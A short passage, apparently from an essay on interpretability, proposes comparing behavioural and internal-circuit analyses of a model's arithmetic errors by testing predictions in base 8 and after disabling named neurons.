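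If the outside team did as well as the inside team, behavioural analysis would have replaced internal analysis for forecasting this model's errors on sums like these. The inside team should have the advantage once conditions change. Both teams could try to predict the model's answers in base 8 without seeing any examples, and then its answers after someone disables a named group of neurons. The outside team has no basis for predicting the effect of disabling the neurons. If the inside team could not predict it either, its description of the circuit would be wrong or incomplete, however well it had forecast the ordinary errors.
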